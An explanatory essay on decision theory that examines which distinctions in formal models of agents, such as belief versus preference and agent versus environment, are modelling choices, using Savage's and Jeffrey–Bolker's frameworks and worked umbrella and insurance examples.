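# Which distinctions in formal models of rational agents are modelling choices

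## What distinctions do formal models of agents draw, and when is one a modelling choice?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they cannot be sure what their choices will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, most often a single person. Agent foundations, a younger field, studies what agents are and how ideal or bounded ones reason. Researchers in both fields build formal models: they represent a situation with a few mathematical objects and prove things about those objects. Before proving anything, they must distinguish the agent from its surroundings, its beliefs from its preferences, and its acts from events that merely happen. They must also specify which person or group makes the decision.

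The situation being modelled may force some of these distinctions. Others may be more like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, where another convention would have worked as well. Telling the two kinds apart takes some care, because textbooks tend to introduce all the distinctions together at the start.

### Savage's table

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published what is now the best-known model of choice under uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Savage starts with states and consequences. States are ways the world may be; the agent has no control over them and does not know which one is actual. Consequences, which many later writers call outcomes, are the good or bad results that matter to the agent. An act is then a function from states to consequences, so it fixes what the agent gets in each state.

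The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. She gives rain a probability of 0.6.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how strongly she prefers one consequence to another. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by the probabilities. For an act f, with P for probability and u for utility, and summing over all states s:

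U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An agent who maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how to learn to reach a goal by interacting with one's surroundings. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes its standard model as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. When the agent sees only part of the state, writers usually call what it sees an observation. A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r after action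 a in state s. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, and its policy is the rule that determines what it does in every state.

The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is just its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and it has to be rescued.

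The umbrella decision also fits the loop if the walker goes out every day. Each morning she sees the sky, takes or leaves the umbrella, and receives a reward of 5, 0 or 10. The numbers are the same as in the table, but they now belong to the environment instead of the walker. In Savage's model, the 0.6 is the walker's own degree of belief and the utilities represent her desires. In the loop, the chance of rain is part of p, which describes the environment, and the rewards come from the environment too. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the agent's body, because it defines the task the agent faces. The word "state" also changes meaning. Savage's agent can't influence the state, whereas the robot's searching runs down its battery and so changes its next state.

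### Four lines in one small decision

A decision table separates belief from preference by assigning probabilities only to states, which are the column headings, and utilities only to consequences, which are the cells. This requires a consequence to be worth the same in every state, but ordinary consequences often are not. Lemonade, for example, is better in hot weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual solution, which is to include the weather in the consequence, so that "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" is one consequence and drinking it in the cold is another.

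The rows are acts and the columns are states. The walker assigns a probability to rain but not to taking the umbrella, and the probability of rain is 0.6 in both rows. *Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) points out that Savage requires states to be causally independent of what the agent does. Rain meets this condition, but a smoker's lifespan does not if the decision is whether to quit. Savage also requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts nobody could perform, such as one that leaves the walker soaked in both rain and sunshine.

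In the table, it is less clear where the walker ends and her environment begins. Listing "take the umbrella" as an action assumes that she controls her arm directly. A modeller could instead count only muscle twitches as her actions and place the arm in her environment. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, including muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The boundary then marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, since someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. The chapter has an exercise on whether a driver's actions are the movements of pedals and wheel, the torques on the tyres, the twitches of muscles, or the choice of where to go, and on whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer or it is "a free choice".

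Finally, the table has a single set of utilities, so it has a single decision maker. But two people might share the umbrella, or the walker at noon might resent the decision made at breakfast. Bradley shows that the columns can stand for times or people instead of states. Someone considering another slice of cake can use one column for pleasure now and another for ill health later. A government planning a motorway can use columns for the people affected. The layout stays the same, but adding utilities across people requires an assumption that adding them across states did not. Each person's utilities represent only how that person ranks things, so one person's 10 is not the same amount of anything as another person's 10.

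### What a representation theorem proves

An observer can hope to learn which acts the walker prefers, but can't observe the 0.6 directly. A representation theorem connects the two by showing that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then there are a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Two of the axioms are completeness (the agent can compare any two acts) and transitivity (if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem of this kind in 1944 for lotteries with given probabilities. Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences.

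Savage infers the walker's probabilities from her preferences between bets. If she would rather have a prize when it rains than the same prize when it does not, she counts as thinking rain more likely than no rain. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her in either weather, so Savage has to require this. His six axioms ensure that a single probability function represents all such comparisons, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's earlier theorem then supplies the utilities.

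Each theorem comes with a statement of how unique the resulting numbers are, which is the part that matters most here. In Savage's theorem, the probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique up to positive linear transformation, so we can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add any constant. If we double the walker's utilities and add 7, the two acts score 17 and 15 instead of 5 and 4, and she still takes the umbrella.

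The uniqueness clause does not allow every change of utilities that preserves the ranking of the three consequences. Suppose dry and encumbered is worth 4, wet 2, and dry and free 8. The ranking is unchanged, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. An observer could detect the difference. With the original utilities, the walker leaves the umbrella at home only when the chance of rain is below one half; with the new ones, she leaves it whenever the chance is below two thirds. The two sets of utilities therefore describe people with different tastes. Under the uniqueness clause, the modeller chooses where zero lies on the scale, but the size of one step in utility relative to another is a fact about the walker, because it is the same on every permitted scale. A weaker clause would leave more to the modeller, and in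 some rival theories even the probabilities are not unique.

Savage's clause compares only descriptions that have the expected-utility form. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, stresses that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms *can* be represented as maximising expected utility, but might also be representable in some other way. This leaves open why the expected-utility description should be the one that captures her beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept this point but hold that inference to the best explanation favours the expected-utility description. That may be right, but the theorem does not supply this argument about explanation.

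### What counts as the same agent

How much of this matters depends on whether the theory is used normatively, to work out how people should choose, or descriptively, to explain or predict how they do. There is also a separate dispute about what the probabilities and utilities represent. On the mentalistic reading, they are real features of a mind, namely degrees of belief and strengths of desire. On the behavioural reading, they only summarise the agent's choices. Suppose two pairs of probabilities and utilities yield exactly the same preferences. A behaviourist takes them to be two descriptions of one agent, while a mentalist takes them to describe two possible agents who choose alike, with at most one description true of the person in question. Philosophers mostly favour the mentalistic reading and economists the behavioural one, but the arguments do not divide neatly by profession. Okasha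 (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, holds that the mentalistic reading is better for descriptive work but that normative work needs the behavioural one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading even for everyday explanation. People explain a choice by citing a plain desire for coffee, whereas the preferences in a formal model are for something like coffee on a morning when one is not running late and there is enough left for the flatmate. It is doubtful that most people have attitudes that detailed.

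### Three questions to ask of a distinction

Call a distinction contingent if the modeller could have drawn it elsewhere, or left it out, and still have described the agent correctly. Three questions help to settle whether one is:

- Does another placement of the line fit the same choices?
- Can a working model do without the line?
- Which results change when the line moves?

Modellers can draw the line between one consequence and another in different places and still fit the same choices. Thoma's handbook chapter gives the example of someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, a cycle that transitivity forbids. If the modeller treats "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" as separate consequences, the person prefers b to the first, c to b, and the second to c, which is not a cycle. Every model of this kind needs to draw the line somewhere, since its table needs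 distinct consequences to put in its cells. But moving the line changes a result that people care about, because a chooser who looked irrational now looks consistent. If modellers may always split consequences in this way, transitivity rules out nothing, so philosophers have proposed limits. John Broome would let a modeller distinguish two consequences only where it is not irrational to prefer one to the other, and Philip Pettit only where they differ in some quality the agent cares about.

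The example also shows that a distinction can be contingent without being useless or arbitrary. Bradley makes this point about whole decision problems. The theory does not require anyone to frame a choice as a table of states and consequences, and most choices can permissibly be framed in many ways, but some framings are better than others. A table for the umbrella decision that left out the weather would omit what the decision depends on, while a column for dust storms on Mars would give the walker irrelevant detail to consider. A good framing also has to suit what the agent can judge, so columns for the weather are of little use if she has no idea how likely rain is.

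Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to agency itself. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on prior commitments about where its boundary lies, which causal variables to use, what counts as having a goal, and what counts as adapting. They call the choice of these commitments arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects in a footnote that this would make agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

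The objection seems too hasty. The number that gives a plank's length depends on the unit, but whether one plank is twice as long as another does not. The frame-dependent view needs an account of which facts about an agent stay fixed across all reasonable frames. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to tell which frames are reasonable. For utility, at least, Savage's theorem gives such an account. Given his set-up, we know exactly which rescalings are permitted and which facts they leave unchanged.

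## Can choices alone show what an agent believes and what it wants?

Savage's uniqueness clause implies that choices show what an agent believes and wants if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, staying dry may be worth more to the walker in one kind of weather than in another, and infinitely many probabilities of rain fit everything she would ever choose. Economists call utility that varies in this way *state-dependent*.

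### Trading probability for utility

Take any agent who maximises expected utility, with probabilities P(s) and a utility u(s, x) for getting consequence x in state s. Pick a positive number g(s) for each state. Multiply each state's probability by its g(s), then divide the results by their sum, Z = Σ P(s)g(s), so that they add up to 1 again. Finally, divide every utility in a state by that state's g(s):

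Q(s) = g(s)P(s) / Z

v(s, x) = u(s, x) / g(s)

In the expected utility of an act f, each g(s) cancels:

Σ Q(s) · v(s, f(s)) = (1/Z) · Σ P(s) · u(s, f(s))

Z is the same positive number for every act, so the new expected utilities rank the acts exactly as the old ones did.

In the umbrella decision, let g be 2 for rain and 3 for no rain. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 both become 1.2, which renormalises to one half each. We divide the utilities by 2 and 3, and then multiply them all by 2.4 to get back to the original scale:

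| | Rain (0.5) | No rain (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 4 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 8 |

On this description, the walker thinks rain exactly as likely as not, and being dry but encumbered is worth 6 to her in the rain and 4 otherwise. Taking the umbrella still scores 5 and leaving it still scores 4. Each act, including acts nobody could perform, gets the same score under both descriptions, so no bet on the weather could show which is right. The earlier switch to utilities of 4, 2 and 8 changed the advice, but this one doesn't, because the probabilities change to offset the change in utilities.

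Since g(s) can be any positive number, the new probabilities can be almost anything. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could give every agent who obeys Savage's axioms the same probabilities, say equal ones for all states, and attribute every difference in their behaviour to what they want. Choices don't even establish whether an agent gives a state zero probability. If her choices don't depend on what she gets in some state, she may be certain that the state will not occur, or she may think it likely but not care what happens to her in it.

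Choices determine more about the agent's utilities than about her probabilities. Rescaling utility within a state changes only the unit, so it preserves her ranking of consequences and her attitude to risk. It does not preserve comparisons between states, such as whether a dollar means more to her in one than in another. For each state, choices over acts fix the product of probability and utility, up to a common unit and a constant that cancels out of every comparison, but they do not fix how to split that product.

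### The wife's insurance

The split matters most when someone has a stake in the event itself. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) adapts an example from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. An insurer offers his wife a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it.

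At that price she is indifferent between buying and not buying. Buying costs her $10,000 if he recovers and gains her $90,000 if he does not, which is the payout less the premium. Let p be her probability that he recovers. Suppose that an extra dollar is always worth a to her if he recovers and b if he stays paralysed. Her indifference means that

p · a · 10,000 = (1 − p) · b · 90,000

If an analyst assumes that money is worth the same to the wife whether or not her husband recovers, then a = b. This gives p = 9(1 − p), so p = 0.9, and she looks like an optimist. But she loves her husband, and extra money means more to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, stipulates that her actual probability of recovery is 10%. With p = 0.1, the equation gives a/b = 9 × 0.9/0.1 = 81, so money is worth 81 times as much to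 her if he recovers. That ratio is extreme, but the analyst would also be wrong with a smaller one. If money were worth only twice as much to her after a recovery, the same premium would imply a probability of about 82%.

The 10% and 90% descriptions differ only by a rescaling. Multiplying the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 by 9 and 1/9 swaps them. Dividing the corresponding values of a dollar, 81 and 1, by the same factors makes a dollar worth 9 in both states. On either description, a dollar payable if he recovers is worth as much to her as nine dollars payable if he does not, and her bets reveal only that exchange rate.

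Paying the wife to be accurate does not help. Experimenters often use a quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error in the reported probability. If someone cares only about her average payment, and money is worth the same to her in every state, she does best by reporting honestly. The wife, however, values money more if her husband recovers, so she does best by reporting 90%. Each report is an act with a payment for each state, so the scoring rule yields the same kind of data as the insurance offer.

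How much the mistake matters depends on how the analyst will use the number. Either description predicts her insurance choices perfectly, so some theorists regard state-independent utility as a harmless normalisation. Tsakas gives a case where the mistake does harm. The husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and relies on his wife's judgement of that chance. If the employer infers a 90% chance from her bets, it will extend the contract even though she believes the chance is 10%.

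### Which prizes count as the same

Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious, but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". His axioms require the agent to rank consequences the same way in every state, and the wife can meet that requirement, since she prefers more money to less whether or not her husband recovers. As Tsakas stresses, this guarantees only that a description with state-independent utilities exists, not that it is the true one. Savage adopts that description by convention.

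A stricter axiom would not help, because an axiom can only rule out preferences, and the true and mistaken descriptions of the wife generate exactly the same preferences. Writing the state into the consequence, as with the lemonade in hot weather, would not help either. Savage's bets need a prize that is available in both states, but "money while he is well" and "money while he is paralysed" would be separate prizes, each available in only one state.

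Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, showed that the convention of treating some prizes as worth the same in every state does not yield a single probability until someone decides which prizes those are. Their currency example works with just two states. Tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen. For small sums, a trader is indifferent between a dollar payable in the first case and a dollar payable in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both, she gives each case a probability of 0.5. But those dollars are 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second, so she is also indifferent between 100 yen payable in the first case and 150 yen payable in the second. If a *yen* is worth the same to her in both, she gives the first case a probability of 0.6, because 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150.

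An agent's preferences can satisfy Savage's axioms whether the modeller lists her prizes in dollars or in yen. If the exchange rate varies between states, Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function for each list, but the two functions differ. The probabilities therefore depend on the modeller's decision about what counts as getting the same prize in two states.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes a similar decision for agents who choose repeatedly and whose tastes can depend on their past. It divides an agent's situation into a physical state and a memory that shapes her preferences, because her behaviour may not show whether a variable affects her beliefs, her tastes or both. This separates beliefs from tastes, but the separation depends on which memories in different physical states the modeller chooses to treat as the same.

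### Probabilities that are really prices

People in finance use the rescaling deliberately. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 tomorrow, and ignore interest. An investor who thinks the two prices equally likely expects $105 on average, and the extra $5 compensates her for the risk. A trader who wants to price other assets can pretend that the share has only a 1/3 chance of rising, which makes its expected value equal to today's price (1/3 × $120 + 2/3 × $90 = $100). An option that pays $20 if the share rises, and nothing otherwise, should then cost 1/3 × $20, or about $6.67.

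The 1/3 is a *risk-neutral probability*, the probability at which someone who cared only about average payoffs would accept the market price. The investor's own probability of 1/2 gives the same prices if a dollar is worth twice as much to her after a fall as after a rise. Traders would be foolish to use the 1/3 as a forecast. The online essay *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* observes that traders often exaggerate the chance of losing money in their models because this makes the mathematics easier, even though they have good reason to estimate it accurately.

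A comment on the essay suggests that new evidence would reveal the pretence. Suppose an entrepreneur has a 10% chance of making $9 billion but tells herself that she has a 90% chance of making $1 billion. She then receives evidence that is twice as likely if the venture will succeed as if it will fail. The 10% should rise to about 18%, which nearly doubles the venture's expected value, whereas her 90% rises only to about 95%.

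This objection works only if she rescales the utility of the venture but forgets to rescale that of the salary she compares it with. New evidence changes the factor Z, but Z is still the same for every act, so it doesn't affect how the acts compare. A salary of $1 billion would have to be worth 1/9 as much to her if the venture succeeds and 9 times as much if it fails. With that correction, she makes the right choices after the evidence. Observing how an agent responds to evidence is therefore not enough to separate her beliefs from her desires.

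### Repairs and the data they need

Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 to study agents who can influence the state. For these agents the rescaling can fail, because it needs Z to be the same for every act. Suppose the wife could hire a nurse who would raise her husband's chance of recovery from 10% to 20%. With the factors of 9 and 1/9 that made her look like an optimist, Z is 1 without the nurse and about 1.9 with the nurse. The two descriptions may then rank her options differently, so what she does to change the odds is new evidence about what she believes and wants.

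Baccelli shows why Drèze's approach is not enough in general. Influencing an event usually requires some sacrifice, so the agent's utilities may depend on her act as well as her probabilities, and the two kinds of dependence can cancel out. Consider an act that pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states. An agent who gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and whose utility is the amount of money, finds the act exactly as good as a certain 25. An agent who thinks that choosing the act shifts the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and whose utility for this act is the square root of the money, also finds it exactly as good as a certain 25. An agent who thinks she can improve her odds by making a sacrifice may therefore behave just like one who thinks she can't. Drèze's approach also doesn't help when the event has already happened and the agent doesn't know the outcome.

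Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) proposed using hypothetical preferences instead. The analyst stipulates a probability and asks the agent what she would choose if she held it. Told to suppose that her husband has a 50% chance of recovery, the wife would pay at most about $1,220 for the $100,000 policy, whereas someone who valued money equally in both states would pay up to $50,000. The analyst can infer the ratio of 81 from her answer, and then the 10% from her real insurance choice. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) similarly has the decision maker rank probability distributions over outcomes as well as the available decisions, which makes her utility unique up to scale. The weakness of hypothetical preferences is that the wife never has to act on them. If we trust what she says she would do with a probability she does not hold, it is hard to see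 why we shouldn't simply ask her what probability she does hold.

Tsakas's repair still uses ordinary bets but adds a second uncertain event, a *proxy*. Suppose the husband is unknowingly in a trial of a drug that aids recovery. His wife knows that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he got. The analyst uses bets to elicit her probability that he got the drug, which is 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he stays paralysed. Each bet pays out in only one state of his health. Within that state, a dollar is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo, so the factor of 81 cancels.

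Let r be her probability that he recovers, given that he is in the trial. Her overall probability that he got the drug has to be 0.50, so 0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50, and r = 0.25. This fixes her probabilities for all four combinations:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he got the placebo, his chance of recovery is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. The placebo does nothing, so she also believes he would have a 10% chance of recovering without the trial.

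The rescaling fails because she knows that the probability he got the drug is 50%. If we apply the factors of 9 and 1/9 to this table, her probability of recovery given the placebo becomes 90%, as the mistaken analyst thought, but her probability that he got the drug rises to 79%.

The method still needs assumptions that no ordinary bet can test. Once his health is settled, the wife must not care whether he got the drug. Learning that he got the placebo must leave her original belief unchanged, and she must accept the 50% figure. Bets can test only the remaining condition, here that her two conditional probabilities differ. Tsakas compares the approach to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers pick a variable for which the untestable assumption is easiest to defend. This choice is an advantage because, if the drug might have side effects she cares about, the analyst could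 instead use a gene that half of all men carry and that affects nothing but recovery. However, the inferred belief is sensitive to small errors. If she had reported 0.45 instead of 0.40, the inferred belief would have been less than 6%.

An analyst who needs to know only the direction of an error in a reported belief, not its size, may need only one extra choice. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, imagines asking a Democrat for the probability that her party's candidate will win, offering a prize to encourage accuracy. The analyst then lets her choose between two coin tosses. In the first, she gets both the prize and a donation to the campaign, or neither. In the second, she gets the prize or the donation, but not both. The donation makes a victory a little more likely, so she will want to combine it with the prize exactly when the prize is worth more to her after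 a victory. That is also when she has an incentive to report too high a probability, so her choice shows whether her error is upward or downward.

Two further studies suggest that beliefs and preferences remain difficult to separate in practice. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, considers people whose beliefs directly affect their well-being, such as patients who avoid a test because they would rather not know the result. Salonia needs choices between plans that determine which options will be open later in each state to recover these people's preferences, beliefs and how they revise those beliefs. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits a statistical model to decisions by language models. Choices under uncertainty can yield precise estimates of expected utilities but little information about the beliefs and utilities behind them.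 The trade-off between beliefs and utilities in this model is only approximate, but fixing the zero and unit of the utility scale does not remove it.

### Belief as a state of mind

Most of these repairs rely on further choices, real or imagined. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) rejects the idea that preferences determine beliefs. In its example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, although these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

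They also pose a dilemma for anyone who wants to define degrees of belief by such a theorem. If the definition is an empirical claim about people, the evidence counts against it, because people break the axioms. Many shoppers will cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer, which is hard to reconcile with maximising expected utility. If the definition is a stipulation, it cannot be false, but then it is unclear why anyone interested in belief should care about the quantity it defines.

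Lyle Zynda has suggested that only the order in which an agent ranks propositions by likelihood is real, because all the numerical descriptions share it. Any assignment of numbers that preserves this order will fit the agent's preferences, given a suitable decision rule, even if the numbers are not probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much, since we could no longer say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another. State-dependent utility makes Zynda's proposal look worse, because even the order can differ between descriptions. The two descriptions of the wife disagree about whether recovery or paralysis is more likely.

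Meacham and Weisberg argue that belief is tied to emotion, perception and memory as well as to preference, and they see no reason to let any one of these ties settle what a person believes. This is persuasive in the wife's case. If a neurologist told her that one patient in ten recovers, and she remembers the figure and repeats it to her sister, then 10% is a better guess at her degree of belief than 90%, whatever she pays for insurance. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives a similar example, in which two philanthropists, April and Autumn, move their money from malaria prevention to research on AI alignment. April now gives the research a 10% chance of success instead of 0.001%, while Autumn now thinks success would be worth 100 trillion lives instead of 10 billion. Each values the research at a billion lives, so they donate alike. But a short conversation would probably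 reveal the difference, because April would talk about the research and Autumn about the moral value of the far future.

Evidence other than choices can also mix belief and desire. The wife's dread might show that she thinks paralysis likely, or only that she thinks it would be terrible. What people say can reflect what they want, too. Democrats and Republicans give very different probabilities for the same election result, and Tsakas points out that they may really disagree or be exaggerating in favour of their own side. The neurologist's figure is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the wife's wishes, although her wishes might have affected whether she believed it.

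*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to test whether language models act on the beliefs they report. If an agent acts on the belief it reports, then once we know the report, the rest of the context should not help us predict its action. The agent does not have to maximise expected utility for the test to work. It can weigh losses more heavily than gains, for example, as long as the context affects how it evaluates its options only through its beliefs.

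Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose many wives value money as this one does, and a scoring rule leads each to report odds of recovery 81 times higher than the odds she believes. Each report then corresponds to exactly one belief, so the reports predict the wives' choices just as well as their beliefs would. The reports would therefore pass the check even though all of them were wrong. Discovering the error would require another kind of evidence, such as what the neurologists had told the wives.

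## What if beliefs and preferences apply to the same propositions?

Savage's table gives probabilities to the columns and utilities to the cells, so nothing in it has both. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this division in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. He gave both a probability and a desirability to every proposition in a single set, such as "it rains", "I take the umbrella" and "I take the umbrella and it rains". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and theorems, so the framework is usually called Jeffrey–Bolker. It still has separate functions for belief and desire, but unlike in Savage's framework, the same preferences can fit different probabilities if the desirabilities also change to match.

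### One set of propositions

The desirability of a proposition, V(A), is the value the agent expects if the proposition is true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, takes an agent to prefer A to B when she would rather learn that A is true than that B is. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true.

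To put the walker's decision into this form we need probabilities for her own acts, which some decision theorists refuse to assign. Suppose she thinks she is as likely to take the umbrella as to leave it, whatever the weather:

| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Take it, rain | 0.3 | 5 |
| Take it, no rain | 0.2 | 5 |
| Leave it, rain | 0.3 | 0 |
| Leave it, no rain | 0.2 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4, as before. But rain now has a desirability too, (0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 0)/0.6 = 2.5, compared with 7.5 for no rain. The proposition certain to be true ("it rains or it doesn't") scores 4.5, which is how good she expects the day to be before she gets any news.

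She can calculate these numbers from any list of possibilities that covers every case without overlap. For example, the 0 for getting wet might be an average over catching a cold and not catching one, and she gets the same number whether or not she lists those cases separately. Joyce calls this *partition invariance*. Savage's formula lacks it, because the formula is guaranteed to give the right answer only when the consequences settle everything the agent cares about. How finely to divide the possibilities is therefore a harmless choice in Jeffrey's theory, but in Savage's theory a division that is too coarse can give the wrong answer.

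Bolker's axioms also require that every proposition can be divided further. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does she might drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp and drowning are. If the division never ends, no proposition has a value independent of belief.

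Some welfare economists want governments to respect people's wants but not their possibly mistaken beliefs, by following their preferences about outcomes and ignoring their preferences about risky prospects. This proposal cannot work in Bolker's framework, which has no outcomes of the required kind. Broome thinks complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes, but Bolker's set of propositions cannot contain them.

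Savage's agent has to rank acts that nobody could perform, but Jeffrey's does not. She combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not", and each proposition keeps the probability she actually gives it. Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, count this as an advantage, because a theory should not make an agent rank things she is certain cannot happen.

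### Averaging and impartiality

Bolker assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and adds two axioms. One of them, *averaging*, applies when A and B cannot both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between A and B, she ranks "A or B" equal to both. Broome notes that this is much weaker than the independence axiom of other theories, which critics of expected utility have often attacked. Independence covers mixtures of A and B with any probabilities, whereas averaging covers only the mixture that the agent's own probabilities produce.

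*Impartiality* is a condition on how we test whether two equally desirable propositions are equally likely. The walker is indifferent between "I take the umbrella and it rains" and "I take the umbrella and it doesn't rain", which both score 5. To compare their probabilities, we join each with a third proposition that is better or worse, such as "I leave the umbrella and it doesn't rain", which scores 10. The first combination scores 7 and the second 7.5. The first is lower because taking the umbrella in the rain is likelier than taking it on a dry day, so it pulls the average further below 10. Equal scores would have meant that the original propositions were equally likely. Impartiality requires that if one third proposition shows them to be equally likely, every other suitable one does too.

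Broome admits that this justification is slightly circular, because it relies on desirabilities being weighted averages, which the axioms are supposed to establish. But Savage's axiom for comparing the probabilities of events has the same defect.

Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, compares impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and examines what is left without it. For any number x and proposition A, let

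J(x, A) = x · P(A) − P(A)V(A)

J is negative if A is better than x, zero if A is as good as x, and positive if A is worse. Suppose we drop the right-hand side of the formula and assume only that J adds up over incompatible propositions and increases with x. We can still define the desirability of A as the x at which J is zero, and these desirabilities still satisfy averaging. Impartiality is equivalent to the further requirement that J splits into a probability and a value, as in the formula. An agent who violates impartiality could therefore have desirabilities that satisfy averaging without any probability function to explain them. Bolker asks how much decision theory is possible for such agents, and leaves the question open.

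### How much the preferences leave open

With both axioms in place, Bolker proves that there is a probability function P and a *signed measure* Q such that the agent ranks propositions by

V(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

A signed measure adds up over incompatible propositions, as probability does, but can be negative. Q is probability multiplied by desirability, so taking the umbrella in the rain has a Q of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

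Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, also discusses how unique these functions are. A second pair, P′ and V′, represents the same preferences exactly when there are four numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition A,

P′(A) = P(A) · (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

The four numbers have to meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, so that better propositions still get higher scores.
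- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is the proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.
- cV(A) + d > 0 for every A, so that every new probability is positive.

If c is 0, then d must be 1, so the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of desirability change, as in Savage's theorem. Any other permitted value of c changes the probabilities too.

For the walker, a = 1.55, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.55 meet the conditions:

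| | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Take it, rain | 0.315 | 7.4 |
| Take it, no rain | 0.21 | 7.4 |
| Leave it, rain | 0.165 | 0 |
| Leave it, no rain | 0.31 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella now scores 7.4 and leaving it 6.5, so she still prefers to take it, and every other comparison between propositions is also unchanged. But the chance of rain has fallen from 0.6 to 0.48, so the two descriptions differ on whether rain is more likely than not. They also differ on what her own act indicates, since the chance of a dry day if she leaves the umbrella is 65% on the new description, up from 40%. She is more optimistic about leaving it but minds carrying it less, and the two changes cancel.

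According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two probability functions that rank all of Bolker's propositions in the same order must be identical. Any two different functions must therefore rank some pair of propositions differently, so Zynda's proposal that only the order is real works no better here than it did with state-dependent utility.

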